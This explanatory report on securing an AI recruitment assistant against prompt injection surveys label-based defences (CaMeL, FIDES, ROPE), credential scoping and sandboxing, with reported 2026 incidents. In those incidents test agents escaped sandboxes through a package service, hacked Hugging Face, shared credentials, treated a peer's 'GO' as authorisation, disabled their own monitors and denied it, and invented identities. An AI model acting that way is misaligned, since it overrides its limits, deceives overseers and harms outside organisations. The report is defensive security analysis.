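| Two models | The planning model handles untrusted text only through named variables | Corrupt the value in a variable |
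| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a whole program before the system reads untrusted text | Corrupt values that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the removal |

The two-model pattern doesn't check the contents of the variables. Suppose a recruiter asks the assistant to send Reid's application to the address the Leeds manager gave in an email thread, and an outsider has added hidden text to that thread. The quarantined model may return the outsider's address, and the privileged model will use it without seeing it.

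CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, adds checks on these values. Willison welcomed it partly because it addresses a flaw in his own pattern. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python before the system reads any untrusted text. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks each tool call against a set of rules. According to the technology news site TechSpot, the interpreter can block a call that involves sensitive data or ask the user to confirm it.

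### A recruitment request in CaMeL

Suppose the recruiter asks the assistant to invite Khan and Reid to interviews on 16 or 18 May 2028, whichever date suits each of them. The applicants have listed the dates they can't make in their cover letters. In a simplified notation, the privileged model could write this program:

```
for a in get_shortlist("LEEDS-07"):
    letter = read_letter(a)
    day = quarantined_model("Which date suits this applicant?",
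                            letter,
                            choices=["2028-05-16", "2028-05-18"])
    send_invitation(to=a.email, date=day)
```

The interpreter runs the loop for Khan first and assigns these labels:

| Value | Who could have influenced it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The two dates on offer | The recruiter | Anyone |
| Khan's address | Khan | Khan and recruiters |
| Khan's letter | Khan | Khan and recruiters |
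| The date chosen for Khan | The recruiter and Khan | Khan and recruiters |

When the interpreter reaches `send_invitation`, it finds that the call comes from the recruiter's request and that Khan may read everything in the email, so it sends the invitation. The chain's rules have to accept an address from the applicant, since applicants normally provide their own.

Suppose Khan's letter contains hidden instructions for the assistant to send Reid's application to Khan. The instructions may influence the quarantined model, but it has no tools, and the program has no step that sends an application. The model can return only one of the two dates, so the worst outcome is that Khan gets the less convenient one.

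The labels matter more when the task requires free text. Suppose the recruiter also wants each invitation to include a sentence about the applicant's strengths, and the privileged model's program gives both applications to the quarantined model in a single query. Hidden text in Khan's letter could make the quarantined model copy Reid's work history into Khan's sentence. Because the sentence comes from both applications, its label lets only recruiters read it, so the interpreter stops the email to Khan, which the plain two-model pattern would have sent.

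The interpreter would also block a harmless sentence from the same query, because the labels depend only on what went into the query. The privileged model can avoid this by writing a program that queries each application separately.

### FIDES and restricted answers

In CaMeL, the plan cannot depend on what the tools return, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, is more flexible. It labels individual fields and hides in variables only those that would lower the trust level of the planning model's context. The model might see when an email arrived but not its subject or body. If it needs a hidden value, it can open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and the rules block many later actions.

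FIDES can also ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer. The answer's label includes its type, such as yes-or-no, a choice from a list or free text. A policy can let a yes-or-no answer influence an action because one bit of information is too little to contain an instruction. In one example from the paper, the agent asks whether any of three emails requests a meeting. If the answer is yes, a further query extracts the details and the agent creates a calendar entry.

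A recruitment assistant could similarly ask whether a letter requests a phone interview. Hidden text in the letter could make the answer wrong, but the assistant would only choose the wrong interview format. Several restricted answers give an attacker more influence, since ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible combinations. A designer should therefore check what the agent could do under each combination. The published tests of FIDES did not include restricted answers, because its developers found them unnecessary for most of the tasks.

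### Results and costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The averages give each setting equal weight.

| Setting | Ordinary agent without rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
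| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES did better than an ordinary agent under the same rules, except in travel, where the rules permitted many actions even after the agent had read untrusted text. But it completed far fewer tasks than an agent without rules. The rules should block some of the tasks it didn't complete, such as following payment instructions in a file. In others, GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised the completion rate in travel from 41% to 68%.

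By AgentDojo's count, 160 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without rules and three against FIDES with rules. Costa and colleagues checked the cases by hand and reduced these counts to 152 and zero. Without its rules, FIDES let 21 attacks through, so hiding untrusted text alone did not stop them all.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injections succeeded under CaMeL's assumptions about the attacker. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. The study used OpenAI's o3, a stronger model than GPT-4o, so these figures don't show that CaMeL is a better design than FIDES. Among the defences they tested that control an agent's actions, Wang and colleagues found similar overheads of up to three times the baseline cost.

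Kolluri and colleagues argue that label checks reduce the need for human approval, a benefit that completion rates don't measure. Companies commonly protect agents by having a person approve each consequential action, whereas an agent with labels needs approval only when an action breaks a rule. Their agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by giving the planning model the rules, so it can take them into account when planning. On AgentDojo, it completed up to 9% more tasks without human help than FIDES did and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. The researchers measured this without attacks and assumed that users would approve the requests in every successful run.

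Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action that depends on it. If an email lists ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten. This could be dangerous in recruitment, because a recruiter who vouches for a CV after reading the visible page would also be vouching for any text hidden in white. The software should show her the exact text the model will receive.

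### Tasks that the agent cannot plan in advance

An applicant may answer an invitation by asking for a phone interview or for a form the recruiter hadn't mentioned. An agent that fixed its whole plan beforehand can't respond to such requests.

*AgentDyn* tests 60 such tasks in shopping, software management and daily life. Every task requires the agent to adapt its plan and includes a helpful instruction from an outside source. For example, a shop may email the agent a code and tell it to log in first. The results below are for GPT-4o, except those for Meta SecAlign, which is a separate model trained to resist injected instructions.

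| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 9.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with three other models, and no attacks succeeded. The zero attack success rate is weak evidence of security, because an agent that completes no tasks gives an attacker little to exploit. The zero completion rate is partly due to the test's design, because *AgentDyn* contains only tasks that a fixed plan can't handle. The testers also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which CaMeL can use to resolve doubtful cases.

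AgentDojo has the opposite bias. *AgentDyn* counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to adapt its plan. In about 20 of them, by Costa and colleagues' classification, the plan or the answer depends on what the agent reads. By either count, most of the tasks suit CaMeL. A provider should look at its own tasks before relying on either result. An assistant that only sends invitations could work well with a fixed plan, but one that handles every reply probably couldn't.

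### Controlling where values may come from

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, leave the plan open and restrict the sources of sensitive values, such as an email's recipient. Before the agent starts, a language model that sees only the user's request and other trusted information sets a rule for each sensitive value. It can require the value to come from one of three places:

- the user's request or verified identity
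- a source that the user named, if the platform can authenticate it
- the user's own protected records

Suppose the recruiter asks the assistant to follow the scheduling instructions in the Leeds manager's email. ROPE can accept an address from a message if the email system has verified the manager as the sender, but not if the message merely claims to be from her. Ordinary software checks that the exact address appears in the text of an approved source, so rewording the hidden instructions doesn't help an attacker.

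ROPE also checks values that the agent writes into trusted records. Otherwise, hidden text could get the agent to save a false address and later treat it as trusted. But the check doesn't show that a genuine value is the right one. If a rule accepts any address on the shortlist, hidden text might still get the assistant to send Reid's invitation to Khan.

On AgentDyn with the small model GPT-4o-mini, ROPE completed 36.7% of tasks when not under attack, compared with 46.7% for the undefended agent, 18.3% for DRIFT and 6.7% for Progent. ROPE reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%, and an automated search for attacks tailored to it was largely ineffective. These results are promising, but they come from ROPE's developers, three of whom also helped to create AgentDyn.

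Conflux lets an agent perform an action only if everyone whose information influenced the action has permission to perform it, a rule much like the one Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends. In an example from Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record using the status in Ben's report. CaMeL would base the plan on Ava's request, but Conflux requires both Ava and Ben to have permission to update the record.

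Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove that no fixed rule based only on the words can block every unauthorised action without blocking authorised ones, because a manager and an applicant could write the same words.

Under this rule, the recruitment assistant couldn't send invitations after reading a cover letter. Conflux describes a way for people to delegate permissions, but the current version doesn't enable it. Conflux makes no claim about usefulness, and its AgentDojo tests covered reading data but not taking actions.

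### What a proof can guarantee

To prove that an agent is secure, researchers first have to define security. A traditional definition, *noninterference*, requires that nothing an attacker observes depends on private data. This is too strict for many useful agents. An assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's free times would violate this definition, even though the user wants it to share those times.

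Dongol proposes comparing the agent with a *reference agent*, which has the same plan and the same runtime checks but a model that never obeys untrusted text. An agent is *relatively secure* if this holds for any two possible versions s₁ and s₂ of the private data:

the attacker can distinguish s₁ from s₂ through the agent ⇒ the attacker can distinguish s₁ from s₂ through the reference agent

Prompt injection must not reveal anything that an attacker couldn't learn by ordinary means. If hidden text makes the meeting assistant send its user's calendar, that doesn't count as a leak, because a genuine meeting request would have produced the same reply. Including a password-reset code in the reply would be a leak, because no genuine request would reveal the code.

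Dongol's main result, the *fence theorem*, concerns software that, when it first reads untrusted data, permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. Any plan is then relatively secure, whichever injected instructions the model follows. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the moments when the model follows injections are fixed in advance. The attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. Dongol checked the proof with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each logical step.

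If the software withdraws the email tool only after the agent has read a hostile email, hidden text in that email can make the agent use the tool in the meantime, and the agent's memory may already contain secrets. If the recruiter approves one use of the tool rather than an exact message, hidden text may make the agent send a different message. Approving the exact message prevents this, although an attacker who can measure timing may still learn something.

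A system that blocks every call is relatively secure, so a provider needs to test usefulness separately. The theorem also assumes that the interpreter works correctly, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) questions CaMeL's choice of programming language for that reason. Even restricted Python has features that make programs hard to analyse in advance. The paper recommends a smaller language with bounded loops and labels built into its data types.

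### Wrong labels and indirect leaks

Labels help only if they are correct when data enters the system, and software may mislabel text that a recruiter pastes into her request. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed version of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so a developer who forgets a label creates a vulnerability. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer but would block more legitimate tasks.

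Information can also leak through an agent's choices. Suppose an assistant contacts an outside checking service only when an application mentions a criminal conviction. The message might contain only the applicant's name, which the service is allowed to see, but its arrival reveals the conviction. FIDES tracks direct copying of data and doesn't prevent such leaks or those through timing. Costa and colleagues consider a complete ban on such leaks too restrictive, because it would rule out most outside communication after the agent has read anything secret. CaMeL's developers demonstrated similar *side channels* in their own system.

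Narisetty and colleagues add that there is still no common, independent test in which skilled attackers adapt to each of these systems. ROPE's own developers ran the automated search against it.

### Manipulated judgements

Even perfect labels would not protect a ranking from manipulation. If hidden text inflates Khan's score, the label correctly shows that Khan could have influenced the score, but a score that had not been manipulated would have the same label.

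Published tests often exclude this kind of harm. Costa and colleagues reduced AgentDojo's count of successful attacks on FIDES to zero, but the cases they excluded from the count included attacks that changed the agent's text without changing its actions. Ma and colleagues exclude misleading replies, and Dongol excludes attacks that make an agent act wrongly without leaking data. These exclusions make sense when the main danger is a stolen file or an unauthorised payment, but they leave out distorted rankings, which matter most in recruitment.

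Restricting a model's answers, for example to yes or no, doesn't keep untrusted data from steering actions. A policy may treat a yes-or-no answer as trusted because one bit is too little to carry an instruction, but one bit can still decide an outcome. If the question is "Should this applicant get an interview?", untrusted text that changes the answer also changes the decision.

Scoring each CV in a separate session limits the harm, because hidden text in a CV can then promote only that CV's author. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that if one model reads all the CVs together, hidden text can also discredit other applicants, for example by telling the model to ignore anyone who worked for a certain company.

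Suppose 200 people apply for five interviews, and two of them hide text in their applications that manipulates the model. If one model reads all the applications together, either of the two might push all the strongest rivals off the shortlist. If each application is scored separately, the two can take at most two of the five places, but that could still exclude two better applicants.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also suggest extracting specific facts from each CV, such as years of experience and level of education, in a fixed format. Ordinary software could then calculate the ranking from those facts. Hidden text might make the model report fifteen years of experience, but it couldn't add a new criterion, and the software could cap the points for experience. A recruiter can also check a fact more easily than an overall score, for example by seeing that the visible CV shows only three years.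 Displaying the passage behind each fact could also reveal the hidden text. However, the ranking would ignore anything outside the chosen criteria, such as relevant experience from an unusual career.

Checking the shortlist this way would catch many applicants who promoted themselves, and the next applicants would move up. It wouldn't reveal when someone else's text had pushed an applicant down, for example through hidden instructions in a former employer's reference. Recruiters could find some of these cases by reading a random sample of low-ranked applications, including their references.

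The case for separate scoring and fixed facts rests on their design, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not measure how well either works. Training the model to ignore injected instructions can protect its judgements as well as its actions, and there is some measured evidence for it. In tests by Jia and colleagues, SecAlign weakened the attacks but also reduced ordinary accuracy. Those tests used tasks such as spam detection, so a recruitment provider would need to run its own. It could rank a set of real applications, add hidden text to some and rank them all again, then record how far the altered ones moved and how many interviews would go to different people.

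## Identity, credentials and isolated execution

Labels and tool-call policies control what a recruitment assistant does with each piece of data. Some cruder limits, which apply whatever the model outputs, come from the account the assistant uses, the secrets it holds, and the files and networks its computer can reach. For example, a database blocks any action that the assistant's account lacks permission for, even if hidden text completely controls the model's output.

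These limits are well understood, but people still have to set them up correctly. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that agents under test had acted on outside systems. In every case, the testers had misjudged what their boundary would keep in.

### Whose account the agent uses

Suppose the supermarket chain has 60 open vacancies with 150 applications each. The Leeds recruiter handles three of these vacancies, so her login gives her access to 450 applications. It also gives her access to her mailbox and the files of the store's current staff. She asks the assistant to invite applicants for one vacancy, LEEDS-07.

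The chain could let the assistant borrow her login, or it could give the assistant an account of its own. That account has to cover all 60 vacancies, because the assistant works for every recruiter. In a third arrangement, software allows a request only if both the recruiter and the assistant may make it. If U is the set of actions open to the user and A the set open to the agent, the permitted set is

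U ∩ A

Adding the set T of actions that the present task needs gives U ∩ A ∩ T, which is close to strict least privilege.

| Arrangement | Applications within reach | Other access | Name in the database's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | 450 | The recruiter's mailbox and staff files | The recruiter, even for the agent's actions |
| Agent's own account | 9,000 | Invitations for all 60 vacancies | The agent, whoever gave the order |
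| Only what both may do | 450 | Invitations for her three vacancies | Both |
| The same, limited to the task | 150 | Invitations for LEEDS-07 | Both, with the task |

With its own account, the agent cannot open the staff files, but it can access twenty times as many applications as it could with the recruiter's login. This also creates a risk of the confused-deputy problem, because a recruiter in Leeds could ask the agent for Glasgow applications that she has no right to see.

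The third arrangement is safer but harder to build, because every service has to identify whom the agent is acting for. The Frontier Model Forum points out that common login standards, such as OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, are designed for predictable software and a single authenticated party. An extension to OAuth can identify both the user and the party acting for her, but this helps only if the database checks both identities. If it can't, a component in front of the database has to check them.

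Some tasks need no account, and some developers offer a "logged out" mode in which an agent works without the user's credentials. The assistant could use this mode to look up train times for the interview invitations.

### Short-lived tokens and credential proxies

The assistant can present a *token* instead of a password. A token is a string that a login service issues for a limited purpose and time. For this task, it might allow its holder to read applications for LEEDS-07 for the next ten minutes. If someone found a copy in a log file the next day, it would no longer work, whereas a password that the chain changes every 90 days probably still would.

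A short token lifetime does little against hidden text in a CV, which takes effect while the token is still valid. The token's narrow scope helps more, because the token gives no access to anything outside LEEDS-07.

Both properties would have been useful in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the public library of AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public data set, all still valid and able to change data. OpenAI had also given many of its test workloads one shared credential for an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents used that credential to leave one another messages, without exploiting any flaw. Separate, read-only credentials would have made this much harder and shown which agent was responsible.

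The Frontier Model Forum sees promise in a stricter approach, where software grants each permission only when a task needs it and revokes it immediately afterwards. This suits one-off requests better than recurring ones, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day. For a recurring task, a named staff member could approve a narrow standing permission and review it periodically.

A *credential proxy* keeps the secret away from the agent. The assistant sends the proxy a request such as "read application 412", with no password in it. The proxy checks the request, adds the database password, forwards the request and returns only the answer. Hidden text can't make the model reveal a password that never enters its input. The case studies that Christodorescu and colleagues collected include leaks of secrets from Devin, a coding agent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*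 (2026) asks outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards to keep the keys for its service outside the test environment.

The proxy has authority that its callers lack, so it can become a confused deputy too. Suppose it holds a password that opens all 9,000 applications and adds it to any request from the assistant. If hidden text makes the assistant request a Glasgow applicant's file, the proxy supplies the password and the database returns the file, exposing the applicant's data even though the password stays secret.

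The proxy therefore has to check that each request is within the permissions set for the recruiter, the assistant and the task. It must get the recruiter's identity and the task from ordinary software, because the model's output could contain an attacker's false claim. The proxy should also tie each secret to one destination. If the model could choose the address, the proxy might send the database password to the wrong server.

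### Passing work to another agent

When an agent hands part of a task to another agent, the second should get no more access than the first has, and usually much less:

rights(second agent) ⊆ rights(first agent)

When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent's permission should also expire no later than the first's. Suppose an assistant may read 150 applications until 5 p.m. and asks a reference-checking agent to contact the two referees of one applicant, Reid. That agent needs Reid's name and the referees' contact details, so it could receive a token that covers only those items, expires at 4 p.m. and can't be passed on. An attacker might still take over the agent through hidden text in a referee's letter, but the token would not give access to the other 149 applications.

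Many systems accept a token from whoever presents it, so anyone who obtains a copy can use it. In the Hugging Face incident, agents posted credentials on an improvised message board for others to use. A system can prevent such reuse by tying each token to a cryptographic key that only one agent's proxy holds.

The agents also passed on supposed permission in ordinary messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that at first did not run code on Hugging Face's systems because it considered this unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took that as authorisation and continued. A message from another agent should never widen access, however official it sounds. If only a token from the login service can grant permission, a "GO" message does not change what the receiving agent can do.

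### What each form of isolation contains

Tokens limit which accounts an agent can use, and a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running programs, limits what the agent can do on the computer itself. Sandboxing matters most for agents that write and run their own code, since a rule about a named tool can't cover everything a program might do.

| Limit | What it contains | What it leaves open |
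|---|---|---|
| Container | Programs see only their own files and processes | Containers share the host's operating-system kernel, so a flaw there can expose the host |
| Virtual machine | Programs run on a separate operating system with simulated hardware | Flaws in the software that simulates the hardware, and any shared folder or network connection |
| File limits | Programs can open only listed folders, and may be unable to change them | Misuse of the files that the task needs |
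| List of permitted network destinations | Programs can't connect directly to anything else | Whatever a permitted destination can do or pass on |

A virtual machine generally gives stronger separation than a container but uses more memory and runs more slowly. Neither protects the files in a folder that the designer shares with it by mistake. For the recruitment assistant, the chain could share the job descriptions as read-only files and provide a working folder that software deletes after each session. Hidden text could then not make the assistant alter a job description or leave a file for a later session.

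Network lists are easy to misread because they show only direct connections. If the assistant may contact the mail server and the mail server may contact anyone, the assistant can reach anyone by email. The designer has to trace every such chain. A destination can also serve several purposes. A site for downloading code usually allows posting too, so a rule that permits downloads should forbid posting.

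On 9 July, one agent in OpenAI's test environment gained control of the virtual machine that hosted its container and tried to connect to the internet. The network controls blocked the direct connection, but the agent then got out indirectly through the package service, which had its own internet access for fetching software. The agent needed packages, but it didn't need a live connection to a service with internet access. A fixed set of approved packages, copied in beforehand, might have been enough for many of the tests.

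### Logs for detection and recovery

Staff can use a log to notice an attack and repair the damage, but a log does not prevent attacks by itself. For each action, the recruitment assistant's log should record the agent, the recruiter, the task, the tool call with its arguments, the token and the network destination. If hidden text in a CV caused 30 wrong invitations, staff could then find out who received them and which CV the assistant had read beforehand.

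Recovery can involve much more than cancelling a token. When OpenAI's staff responded on 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Revoking only the original credential would have left those accounts working.

Logs also have to be kept long enough to investigate incidents discovered months later. Anthropic began searching its old test records on 23 July 2026 and found incidents dating back to April. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the evidence of the earliest incidents. But a recruitment assistant's log contains applicants' personal data, so it needs access restrictions and a deletion date.

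The agent must not be able to change its log or switch off its monitor. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports two cases from October 2026 in which OpenAI's agents disabled or weakened monitoring during coding jobs. One agent then denied doing so. The log should sit on a separate machine, under an account the agent can't use, so that the agent can add entries but not edit them.

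### The test environments that failed in 2026

| Tester | What the testers had relied on | Why it failed | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents could fetch packages but not reach the internet or one another | The package service gave them a route to both, and the monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on these tests | Virtual-machine sandboxes, two independent layers of network control, continuous testing and faster shutdown |
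| Anthropic | A partner's test environment had no internet access | A misconfiguration had left access open, and nobody watched the runs live | Checks of isolation before every cyber test, and monitors that can stop a run |
| AISI | Agents would use the internet only for legitimate parts of the task, such as downloading tools | Access was wider than the task needed, and no monitor watched the runs live | Finer network controls, internet access only with a stated reason, and live monitoring |

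All three were testing how well models could attack computer systems, with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

OpenAI had warnings well before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test run didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI blocked the known weaknesses and restarted the tests on 7 July without establishing that no others existed. The next day, agents were back on the internet by another route.

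Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The evidence for May and June comes mainly from OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

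OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company improved the system's ability to spot such behaviour after studying this incident, so the claim gives little idea of how well the system would catch something unfamiliar. A second change, which depends less on recognising the attack, is that responders to the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the June alert might have stopped the run if OpenAI had rated it as severe.

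Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that reached the internet without breaking out of their test environment. It attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that ran the environment. The prompt stated that the models had no internet access, so they treated real companies' systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006, affecting three organisations. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

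Spot checks would probably have missed the harmful runs because there were only six. A random sample of 1,000 records would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of them. A connection test from inside the environment would have revealed the open network before the first run.

Anthropic now wants testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. An instruction stays valid even when the configuration is wrong. However, it does not enforce the limit, and models behave differently. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, whereas a newer research model stopped.

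In the British case, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, so it wasn't an escape. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents aimed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious one, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI had isolated the agents in virtual machines, and none of them tried to break out. They acted through the internet connection they had been given.

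General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so staff acted up to three days after it started.

These figures don't predict how often a recruitment assistant would misbehave, because the agents were trying to break into systems and some had tasks that were difficult or impossible. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that the prompts and surrounding software of its commercial products can make such break-ins over a hundred times rarer. The mistakes about the boundary are easier to imagine at other companies, because any company can leave a connection open or forget what an internal service can reach.

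### Testing the boundary of a high-risk system

A provider and a deployer could easily have the same misunderstanding as Anthropic and Irregular. The software company may assume that the supermarket's firewall blocks outside connections, while the supermarket assumes that the product blocks them. The instructions for use should state who sets each limit and who checks it.

The check itself should start from inside the sandbox, with invented applicants in the database. Before release and after every change, testers could make the assistant's software attempt the following:

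- connect to a harmless outside server that the testers control, both directly and through each service the assistant uses
- open an invented application for a vacancy outside the task
- use an expired token, and one that belongs to another agent
- edit the log and stop the monitor

Every attempt should fail and set off an alert that somebody responds to. A fake application can also stay in the live database as a tripwire, since no legitimate task would open it.

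These tests cover only the routes that people thought of. Anthropic therefore asks its partners to have the model itself look for a way out before a cyber test, under close supervision and without internet access. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test its boundaries regularly. A provider of recruitment software may not need such a test if its assistant can't run code, but an agent with command-line access should be tested this way.

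Tests should also include tasks that the assistant can't complete, such as inviting an applicant who left no contact details. The assistant should report the problem and stop. If it searches other records for an address instead, the provider has found a fault that solvable tasks would not have exposed.

An assistant still has the access its work requires, even when the boundary around it passes every test. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Such scripts would have been harmless in a sandbox with no mail connection, but an assistant that sends invitations needs that connection.

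If ordinary software sends the invitations instead, the agent that reads the CVs can run in a sandbox with no outside connection. Text hidden in a CV would then have no direct way to send data out, though it could still distort the ranking.
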